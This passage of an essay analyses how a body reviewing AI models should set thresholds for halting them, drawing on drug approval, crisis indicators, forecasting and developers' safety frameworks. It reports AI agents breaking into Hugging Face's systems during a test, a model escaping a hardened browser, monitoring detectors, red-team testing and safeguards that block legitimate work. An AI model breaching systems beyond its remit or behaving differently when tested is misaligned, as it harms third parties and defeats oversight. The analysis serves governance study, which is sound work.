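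Liability for misses could correct the developer's ratio in the same way. In Tan's race between two rivals, a disaster harms both, so liability has to reach twice the loss that either would suffer before it removes the cases in which they deploy at a loss to society. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a miss causes $1 trillion of damage and the developer has $50 billion, it pays for at most 5% of the damage, which lowers the ratio from 1,000 for society to at most 50 for the developer. After an extinction, nobody could collect. Tan accepts this but argues that liability would still deter unsafe deployment, because small disasters and total ones come from the same failures and a developer can't tell beforehand which it is risking.

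### Who should weigh the errors

In philosophy of science, inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

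If Rudner is right, the experts at the review body can't avoid choosing between the interests of developers and those of the public. To avoid this, Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956 that scientists report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide how to act on it. Under his proposal, the body's experts would publish that a model scored 1.8, that this score is about five times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and that the probability of danger is about 5% if one model in 100 is dangerous. The legislature would supply the cost ratio or the cap. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts a claim about the evidence, and that this claim could also be wrong.

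Heather Douglas extended this argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Her main case was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed tumours. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous makes false alarms more likely, and calling it healthy makes misses more likely, so these judgements affect the balance of errors before anyone chooses a significance level. Douglas argued that scientists should consider the consequences of error outside science when making them.

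The review body's evaluators would have to judge many ambiguous answers, much like the doubtful slides. Suppose they treat every ambiguous answer from a model as harmless, and this lowers all scores by half a point. If nobody recalibrates the threshold of 1.645, which was set to meet the legislated 5% cap, the false-alarm rate falls to 1.6% and the hit rate to 44%. The effect is the same as raising the threshold to 2.145, which is almost exactly what the self-interested developer chose. The evaluators would have undone the legislature's decision without any change to the statute.

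I think Jeffrey's division of labour is the right default for setting the threshold itself. Experts on AI know more than the public about what models can do, but not about how much a company's losses should count against a stranger's life. They may also have an interest in warning too little or too much, depending on whether they work for a developer or for an organisation that exists to give warnings. The public may weigh the errors differently from the officials who act in its name. In American studies of adults eligible for jury service, for instance, only a minority agreed with Blackstone's preference for letting the guilty go free rather than convicting the innocent.

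Douglas's argument limits what that division can achieve, because no legislature can vote on every ambiguous answer. But it can require evaluators to write down how they will score such answers before seeing them, and require the body to recalibrate its threshold on models known to be safe whenever the scoring changes. In the example, recalibration would lower the threshold from 1.645 to 1.145, returning the false-alarm rate to 5% and the hit rate to 64%. Recalibration would not help if the evaluators gave the benefit of the doubt only to models from developers they trusted, since the average safe score might hardly move.

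## What happened in fields that have tried both rules

Drug regulators, economists who try to predict financial crises, and weather forecasters had to choose thresholds long before anyone reviewed an AI model. In each field, people have compared a fixed threshold with one based on costs, though usually by calculation rather than by using both and counting the harm. Psychologists have also tested whether the thresholds people set by hand match those given by the expected-cost formula.

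### Drug approval

According to draft guidance the FDA published in January 2026, companies almost always design their trials so that a useless drug would pass no more than 2.5% of the time. If passing a useless drug counts as a miss and rejecting an effective one counts as a false alarm, this is a Neyman–Pearson cap on misses.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which rate of false approvals would do patients the least harm on average. The rate was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual cap, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is below the cap. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States.

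They measure harm in lost health instead of money. Each condition has a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death), such as 0.005 for mild anaemia and 0.519 for the last phase of cancer without medication. They calculate a disease's severity by adding a year's deaths to the years of health patients lost to disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same formula, applied to the side effects of medical treatment, gives 0.07, which they use as the harm of approving any useless drug. Rejecting an effective drug is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, and about 0.7 times as bad for prostate cancer.

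The trial compares two groups of equal size. The drug either improves the outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation or does nothing except cause side effects, and the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. A larger trial reduces both errors, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and delays an effective one for everybody else. Montazerhodjat and Lo therefore choose the size of the trial and the threshold together:

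| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best false-approval rate | Effective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 98.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

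The best rate rises with a disease's severity and hardly depends on the number of patients once the disease affects more than about 200,000 people. Suppose 100 useless and 100 effective drugs for pancreatic cancer each go through a trial with 1,027 patients per group. Under the 2.5% cap, the agency approves two or three of the useless drugs and rejects 19 of the effective ones. At a 27.9% rate, it approves 28 useless drugs and rejects one effective one. By the weights above, the cap does about five times as much harm after the trial as the 27.9% rate.

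Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from a trial's error rates to the disease they would suit, as one can work backwards to the review body's implied cost ratio. A trial with a 2.5% false-approval rate and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would be the best choice for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02. All 25 diseases on their list are more severe.

The 1.2% false-approval rate for prostate cancer is best only if the company also recruits about 1,070 more patients per group than the 1,345 in a conventional trial with 90% power. At the conventional size, with the same costs, the best rate is about 4.2%, which is more lenient than the cap. The pancreatic cancer result doesn't depend on a larger trial, since the best rate at the conventional size would still be about 18%.

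How an agency uses the extra evidence matters too. Regulators often want success in two separate trials, and Witt simulated a similar requirement. One study with 105 participants per group separated real effects from null ones slightly better than two studies of 64 per group that both had to succeed, even though the two studies used more people in total. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. Suppose the review body scores each model twice, with independent errors, and halts it only if both scores are high. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it catches 80% of dangerous models. If it instead halts a model when the average of the two scores is high, it catches 88% at the same false-alarm rate.

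### What the critics of a flexible threshold reply

The results depend on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, Montazerhodjat and Lo's best false-approval rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. If the chance is only 10% and the trial stays the same size, the formula gives a best rate of about 8.5%. The harm from side effects matters less. Doubling it lowers the best rate to about 20% at the same trial size.

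Robert Kemp and Vinay Prasad, two doctors, object to relaxing the threshold at all. In *Should we accept higher p values than 0.05 for new cancer drugs?* (2017), a reply to a paper on cancer by Montazerhodjat and others, they argue that approved cancer drugs already have very uncertain benefits, for reasons that have little to do with the significance level. A third of these drugs win approval through studies with no control group. Two-thirds rely on a substitute for survival or quality of life, such as tumour shrinkage, and no study has documented a correlation with survival for 45% of the substitutes that the FDA accepts. Some trials compare the new drug with one that doctors have already abandoned. In a set of 71 approvals for solid tumours, the median gain in survival was 2.1 months.

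This is a good argument against taking the nominal error rate at face value. If flaws in trials raise every drug's test statistic by half a standard deviation, the true rate of false approvals rises from 2.5% to about 7% under the cap, and from 28% to about 47% under the cost-minimising threshold for pancreatic cancer. But it doesn't justify choosing 2.5%, because an agency that knew the size of the bias could raise the cutoff by the same amount and restore its intended error rates under either rule. Kemp and Prasad don't explain why the cap should be the same for a disease that kills nearly all patients as for one that most survive.

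Another worry is that giving useless drugs a 28% chance of passing would attract more of them, as incentive theories of approval predict. Fewer than half of applicants would then have an effective drug, and the agency would have to recalculate the threshold.

The FDA has moved a little towards flexibility. Its draft guidance, which isn't binding, keeps the 2.5% cap as the default. But for trials that use Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior probability, it lists other criteria a company could propose. One is to minimise expected loss, counting the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of not approving an effective one. More complex criteria might also consider how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

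In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, the statisticians Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcome the change and call it a major break from the past. They say the agency would no longer insist on a false-approval cap when there is substantial prior information, but would still do so otherwise. They think this is logical, because the cap is calculated on the assumption that the drug has no effect, which earlier evidence may already contradict. They also warn that a company may choose an optimistic prior. In the pancreatic example, even a modest increase in the prior from 50% to 60% nearly doubles the best rate of false approvals. Gelman and his co-authors therefore want companies to state the prior clearly, show how much it affects the result and agree on the criteria for success in advance. A review body that let developers supply the base rate would need at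 least the same safeguards.

They point out that the draft is less concrete about these criteria than about priors, which leaves room for case-by-case decisions. They cite a survey of 912 FDA applications in which the agency did not consistently cite its own earlier reasoning. Case-by-case decisions are harder for companies to predict than a fixed cap, though the cap may be the wrong number for most diseases.

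### Financial crises

Economists who try to predict banking and currency crises watch indicators such as credit growth and issue a signal when one crosses a threshold. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart, whose work in the 1990s made this approach popular, chose the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate.

The noise-to-signal ratio needs no cap, base rate or costs, but minimising it favours warning less, because the ratio keeps falling as the threshold rises whenever higher scores are stronger evidence of danger. For the review body's test, it is 0.08 at a threshold of 1.645, 0.03 at 2.33 and 0.009 at 3, where the body misses 84% of dangerous models. A short record makes this worse. If an indicator has crossed some very high threshold only once, and a crisis happened to follow, its ratio there is zero.

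Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken, economists at the European Central Bank, replaced the ratio with a loss that depends on the policymaker's preference:

loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate,

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the policymaker minds misses. Anyone can keep the loss down to θ by never warning, or to 1 − θ by always warning. Alessi and Detken therefore define the usefulness of an indicator as the smaller of these two numbers minus the loss from following it. If the usefulness is negative, the policymaker would do better to ignore the indicator. The table applies their formula to the review body's test, and compares the best threshold for each preference with the 5% cap on false alarms:

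| θ | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Usefulness at the best threshold | Usefulness under the 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 2% | 54% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.69 | 5% | 38% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 38% | 5% | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 54% | 2% | 0.03 | −0.23 |

Every row uses the same test, but it is more than ten times as useful to a policymaker with balanced preferences as to one who cares mainly about one error, because someone at either extreme has nearly decided before seeing the evidence. The last column keeps the threshold fixed as the preference changes. The 5% cap is almost ideal at a θ of 0.2, but above about 0.72 it is worse than warning every time.

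A θ of 0.5 sounds neutral, but it weighs error rates, not errors. When one model in 100 is dangerous, one percentage point of the miss rate is a single model in every 10,000, and one point of the false-alarm rate is 99 models. Treating the two points as equally bad means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Peter Sarlin corrected this by multiplying each error rate by how often its state of the world occurs, so that the preference applies to individual errors. He also expressed usefulness as a share of what a perfect indicator would achieve. For the review body, the results are:

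| Cost ratio | Best policy without a test | Share of a perfect test's benefit that this test provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never warn | 5% |
| 10 | Never warn | 28% |
| 99 | Either | 68% |
| 1,000 | Always warn | 28% |
| 10,000 | Always warn | 5% |

With Sarlin's correction, a policymaker who thinks the two errors are equally bad gains almost nothing from the test, because danger is so rare that never warning is nearly the best policy. On Alessi and Detken's measure, with θ set to 0.5, the same test would have scored 0.34 out of a possible 0.5 for that policymaker. An economist can therefore make an indicator look valuable or worthless without changing the evidence, and past crises can't settle which preference is right. The sensible response is to publish the usefulness for a range of preferences, as the tables do, and let readers find the row that matches their own.

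### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can often avoid choosing a threshold by publishing a probability and letting each user decide what to do about it. In the standard cost–loss model, a user can pay C to protect something, or leave it unprotected and lose L if the bad weather comes. Protection costs less on average when the probability is above C/L. This is the expected-cost rule. A false alarm and a hit each cost C and a miss costs L, so the cost ratio R is (L − C)/C and the probability at which to act, 1/(1 + R), is C/L.

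Suppose two fruit growers can each pay £1,000 to protect their trees from frost for a night. A night of frost without protection would destroy £20,000 of the first grower's fruit and £2,000 of the second's, so the first should pay for protection when the probability of frost is above 5%, and the second when it is above 50%. On 40 nights of the season, the forecaster puts the probability at 10%, and frost comes on four of them. The first grower spends £40,000 on protection and avoids losing £80,000. The second does nothing and loses £8,000, when protection would have cost £40,000.

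A forecaster who could only warn or stay silent on those nights would have failed one of the growers. A warning would have cost the second grower £32,000 if he obeyed it, and silence would have cost the first £40,000. No choice of α or of an average cost ratio removes this problem, because the growers' situations differ. If the forecaster gives a probability instead, the growers need to agree only on the forecast. The forecaster doesn't need to know the value of anyone's crop, and each grower bears the results of his own decision.

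Suppose the two orchards share one sprinkler system, which protects both or neither. Their combined costs and losses give a threshold of £2,000/£22,000, or about 9%, so the system runs on a night with a 10% chance of frost. On average, the first grower gains £1,000 and the second loses £800. Together they gain £200, but the second grower is paying to protect somebody else's fruit and has good reason to argue for a higher threshold. Publishing the probability doesn't help him, because he can't act on it alone.

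Users can make a few choices about AI separately, but the decision to halt a model has to be made for everyone at once. If the review body published a 5% probability that a model gives dangerous medical advice, a hospital could decline to use it while a software company went ahead. But if the danger is that someone will use the model to start a pandemic, the hospital's refusal protects nobody, including its own patients. The probability is still worth publishing, as Richard Jeffrey proposed, but somebody has to set one threshold for everyone.

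### Whether people set thresholds as the formula requires

Even a person who accepts the expected-cost rule may apply it badly. In a 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, participants adjusted a detection system's threshold themselves. According to *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, judged by an expected-value calculation. They still performed almost as well overall as people whose system set the best threshold automatically.

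These two findings are compatible because small errors in setting the threshold raise the average cost only slightly, while large errors raise it much more. For the review body at a cost ratio of 1,000, setting the threshold a quarter of a point above or below the best value raises the average cost by only 3% or 4%.

Botzer and colleagues ran their own experiment with 72 engineering students as quality inspectors. A light turned red if a product was probably faulty and green if it was probably sound, and the students decided whether to produce it. They could move the threshold for the red light after every ten products. In some batches 15% of the products were faulty and in others 85%. One type of error cost 120 points and the other 50, and the costs switched between batches. The students knew all these figures and saw the result of every decision.

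They moved the threshold in the right direction but much too little, especially in response to the costs. When the costs switched, the likelihood ratio at the threshold should have changed by a factor of about 5.8, but on average it changed by a factor of about 1.6. When the share of faulty products changed, the ratio should have changed by a factor of 32, but it changed by a factor of about seven. Psychologists have found this pattern often enough to name it "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the likelihood ratio at the threshold.

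If the review body's members were as unresponsive to costs as the students were, raising the cost ratio from the 27 implied by the cap to 1,000 would lower their threshold from 1.645 to about 1.17 instead of −0.16. They would halt 12% of safe models and might believe they had given a catastrophe its full weight. This extrapolates from students who played for at most seven dollars, with costs that differed by a factor of only 2.4, so the exact figure means little. I still expect the error to be in the same direction.

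Botzer and colleagues also varied what the students saw while choosing a threshold. One group saw the hit and false-alarm rates for each possible threshold, another saw how likely a product was to be faulty after a red light and after a green one, and a third saw neither. The students who saw the probabilities lost 8.7 points per product on average, against 9.9 for those who saw the rates and 11.8 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically reliable. The students who saw the probabilities adjusted their thresholds almost correctly for the share of faulty products but nearly ignored the costs, and their settings looked most like an attempt to be right as often as possible.

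This counts against stating a warning rule only as a false-alarm rate, as the Neyman–Pearson rule does. People use the threshold better when they know what share of warnings will be true. But this share depends on the base rate, which the experimenters simply told the students.

The share of true warnings also affects whether people obey. Botzer and colleagues cite a study by Getty, Swets and others in which operators responded more slowly, and less often, to alarms that were usually false. That is a problem for a body whose threshold with the lowest expected cost makes 98% of its warnings false, unless the law enforces its halts. But in Botzer and colleagues' own experiment, the students followed the light more than 90% of the time.

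### Dangers with no past cases

The drug calculation works partly because the losses in it have an upper limit. Death has a weight of 1 and the side effects of a useless drug have a weight of 0.07, so rejecting an effective drug is at most about 14 times as bad as approving a useless one, however deadly the disease. For the pancreatic cancer trial, even that ratio would raise the best false-approval rate only to about 32%. Doctors can also count the deaths from pancreatic cancer each year. Nobody has a comparable limit or count for an AI catastrophe.

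Financial crises are closer to the review body's problem, because they are rare and their causes change. Economists can still test an indicator on past crises, but a small number of crises gives only a rough estimate. If an indicator gave a signal before eight crises out of ten, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. No such interval can be calculated for a danger that has never occurred.

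The weather model also depends on a track record. Growers can trust a 10% forecast because frost arrives about a hundred times in a thousand such forecasts. Forecasters find out within a day when they are wrong and can correct themselves. A body that gives a 1% probability of catastrophe can't earn trust that way.

Some methods from these fields don't need data on past disasters. The review body can choose the amount of testing and the threshold together, as Montazerhodjat and Lo did for clinical trials. It can also compare a proposed threshold with halting every model and with halting none, as Alessi and Detken did for their warnings, and reject the threshold if either alternative does better over the whole range of costs that people take seriously. Finally, it can have a computer calculate the threshold, since the students adjusted theirs too little even when they knew every input.

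AI evaluation can't borrow these fields' data. The nearest substitute is data on milder harms of the same kind, such as ordinary fraud or hacking that models help criminals commit, which happen often enough to show whether high scores preceded them. This data would test the evaluators and their procedures, but it would be weaker evidence about the hit rate for catastrophes, because a model capable of causing one might not score like a stronger version of a model that helps with fraud.

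## How AI developers and governments set the threshold now

The largest AI developers review their own models. They publish frameworks that describe which abilities would lead them to delay a new model or add safeguards, and the European Union and California ask them to have such documents. Developers define the dangers in some detail but mostly leave open how strong the evidence of a danger has to be, which is what the Neyman–Pearson and expected-cost rules determine.

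### What triggers a response

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two levels. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

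OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is the closest the framework comes to a cost for a miss. It gives no probability that a model at either level would cause such harm and no cost for holding back a safe model, so nobody can work out a cost ratio from it.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that count as a sign that a model may have reached a given level of a dangerous ability. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper work, such as having outside experts try to draw out the ability. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

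OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is the hit rate, and precision is the share of warnings that are correct. OpenAI gives no figure for either, and the two are hard to achieve together when the danger is rare. In the running example, where one model in 100 is dangerous, the review body caps its false-alarm rate at 5% and has a recall of 64% and a precision of 11%. For both to reach 90%, its test would need a discriminability of about 4.4 instead of 2.

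*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that other developers use similar levels in different ways. Meta withholds a model or stops developing it when the model reaches such a level. Anthropic and OpenAI treat the levels more as a series of steps, each requiring stricter security and safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases for particular risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. A developer that requires one takes "dangerous" as the default, as the prospective user of Neyman's chemical did.

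The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to asking for a stated level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers must compare their risk estimates with acceptance criteria and leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that did not reveal everything a model can do, improvements made after the tests, and users who bypass the safeguards. But a developer may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate", rather than as a probability.

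The protection a margin gives depends on its size. Suppose weak testing lowers the scores of dangerous models by half a point, so that the review body's hit rate at a threshold of 1.645 falls from 64% to 44% without anyone noticing. A margin of half a point lowers the threshold to 1.145, which brings the hit rate back to 64% but raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 13%. A developer that chooses its own margin therefore also chooses its own error rates, even if it doesn't calculate them.

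California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they define their thresholds. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It does not specify how probable the harm must be to meet that definition, and each developer chooses its own thresholds.

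### Abilities in place of risk levels

Older industries define their thresholds in terms of risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator calls a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues, who give these examples, say that AI developers use a model's abilities as a proxy for risk, and that this proxy reflects whether harm is possible but often leaves out how many people would try to cause it and how well others could defend themselves.

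The review body could derive its threshold from a limit on risk, but only with numbers that it doesn't have. Suppose a legislature accepts a one in 10,000 chance per year that a missed model causes a catastrophe. The body reviews 20 models a year, of which one in 100 is dangerous. If one missed dangerous model in 1,000 causes a catastrophe, the body can miss up to half of the dangerous models, so it can set its threshold at 2 and halt 2% of safe models. If one in ten does, the body can miss only 0.5% of them, so it has to lower its threshold to −0.58 and halt 72% of safe models. Nobody can check which probability is right.

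A good reason to write thresholds in terms of abilities is that evaluators can observe whether a model breaks into a well-defended computer, and people who disagree about the odds of a catastrophe can still agree on the result. However, the threshold stays the same when the danger changes. If hospitals let their computer security decline, the same model becomes more dangerous, but its level under the framework doesn't change.

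Developers also often judge risk by how much a model adds to a baseline, which may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the risk from the one before, eight releases can more than double the risk even though each one passed.

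They also think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to frontier AI, because uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. Anthropic and Meta nevertheless referred to weighing benefits against risks in their 2025 frameworks. One alternative is robust decision-making, in which climate and disaster planners test each option against many plausible futures instead of one best estimate. Ziosi and colleagues consider its suitability for frontier AI largely untested.

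### "Cannot rule out"

A developer that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability appears to presume danger and fix the miss rate. OpenAI used the phrase about a model in August 2026 but did not give a miss rate.

Without a number, the phrase has at least two meanings. It can mean that a dangerous model could quite easily have produced these results, or that the probability of danger, given the results, is still too high. Suppose the review body limits its miss rate to 1%, which puts the threshold at −0.33. If a model scores 0, which is above the threshold, the body can't rule out danger in the first sense, however rare dangerous models are. In the second sense, the answer depends on the base rate. If one model in 100 is dangerous, the probability that this one is dangerous is about one in 740. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the probability is about one in 74,000, which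 many people would regard as ruling out danger.

Taken literally, the phrase would also apply to almost every model, because a weak test can rule out very little. OpenAI's framework avoids this by presuming that a model lacks the ability until there is some positive sign of danger. If the model's automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the ability and recommend no further action. Once there is a positive sign, the presumption reverses, and the developer needs good evidence to clear the model.

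The initial screen therefore limits how many dangerous models the cautious second stage can catch. If the review body looked closely only at models that scored above 1, it would miss at least 16% of dangerous ones, however strictly it judged those models. The "cannot rule out" standard protects well against misses, but only among models the initial screen has flagged.

OpenAI applies the same pattern, over minutes instead of weeks, to models in training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which alert staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes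 that the alarm is false.

OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate for this system, and the unit of any such rate would matter greatly. A detector that wrongly flagged one token in ten million would raise 100 false flags for every billion tokens. The later stages presumably remove most of these, or the staff could not investigate each one in half an hour.

### How much testing it takes to rule a danger out

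A developer could instead derive the standard of evidence from costs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much testing this would take for the most common kind of safety test, in which evaluators try to prompt a model into giving harmful answers and count how many attempts succeed.

The calculation compares an unsafe model, which gives a harmful answer at some rate, say one time in 100, with an acceptable model that does so half as often. A harmless answer is slightly more probable from the acceptable model, so each one multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. After n harmless answers in a row, the likelihood ratio is (0.99/0.995)^n.

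Kaur then applies the expected-cost rule. If deploying an unsafe model costs L times as much as an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy once the odds of danger are at or below 1/L. Starting from even odds with an L of 100, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 0.01, which takes 915 harmless answers. The table gives Kaur's figures for rarer harms, and for an L of 10:

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Harmless answers needed, L = 10 | Harmless answers needed, L = 100 |
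|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur treats 100,000 as the most prompts a test could feasibly include, so a harm rate of one in 10,000 is barely testable at an L of 100, and a rate of one in 100,000 is not testable even at an L of 10.

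Starting from even odds that a model is dangerous is pessimistic. With the review body's base rate of one in 100 and cost ratio of 1,000, a model would need to give about 460 harmless answers before release at a harm rate of one in 100, and 46,250 at one in 10,000. For a given harm rate, the number required depends only on the odds of danger multiplied by the cost ratio, as in the threshold formula. If the body thought a miss only 27 times as bad as a false alarm, that product would be below one and it would release models without testing them.

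The figures also assume that the answers are independent, that the scoring is correct, that the test prompts resemble those in real use, and that the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. Test writers often produce families of prompts from one template, so the answers may not be independent. With families of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur's correction raises the number of prompts needed from 915 to about 1,740. Kaur also compared two well-known test suites with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries, but concedes that ordinary queries are a poor guide to what attackers would type.

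An acceptable model would also rarely pass. At a harm rate of one in 200, a model has only about a 1% chance of giving 915 harmless answers in a row, so a body that required this would have a false-alarm rate of about 99%. It could allow a few harmful answers if it used more prompts. Each harmful answer doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, and it takes about 138 more harmless answers to cancel that increase. With 5,000 prompts, the same standard of evidence would permit up to 29 harmful answers, and about 82% of acceptable models would pass.

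More discriminating tests need fewer trials. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign by skilled attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Three independent campaigns that all fail are then stronger evidence than the 915 harmless answers, and 73% of acceptable models would pass all three. Measuring the real success rate against unsafe models requires a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the results. In nine public safety documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful answers and an exact number of trials, so readers of such documents usually can't tell how much risk a test has ruled out.

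### The Astra case

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the break-in. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was not involved.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert opinion and a few days of preliminary test results.

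OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it could act as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that many Astra workloads remained paused. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

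OpenAI's framework calls for halting all further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet placed Astra at that level, and it let work continue where its new controls were in place. The company itself decided that those controls were good enough.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

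OpenAI reports that the August warning was a hit, which further testing confirmed after 25 days. But OpenAI was judging its own warning. The designation also still required judgement, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the published examples are a browser and an operating system. One hit is also weak evidence about the threshold, because a developer that warned about every model would have been right about Astra too.

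OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. As a hit rate for the safeguards, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks in its tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not publish the rate at which the safeguards block legitimate requests, but it warned that they would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

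### Who paid

OpenAI bore much of the burden itself. It said the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Some of this would have happened without the warning about Astra. In August the company linked its slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face attack, but in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the attack.

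A developer that pays for its own halts but bears little of the harm from a miss would normally be expected to warn too seldom. The attack on Hugging Face probably weakened this tendency at OpenAI, because it gave managers a recent example of the harm and a strong reason to worry about their reputation.

Customers also waited longer for the model, and some of them then had legitimate work interrupted. Security researchers outside the first group of testers had to do without its best abilities. OpenAI announced no compensation for any of them. In November, OpenAI released another model at the Critical level, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Keeping such a model from defenders leaves the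 flaws in place for longer, which puts the browser's users at risk. Releasing it to everyone would let attackers find the flaws too, so a vetted release is easier to defend than either extreme.

### When rivals carry on

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Because of the disadvantages of acting alone, it replaced this promise in February 2026 with a policy under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

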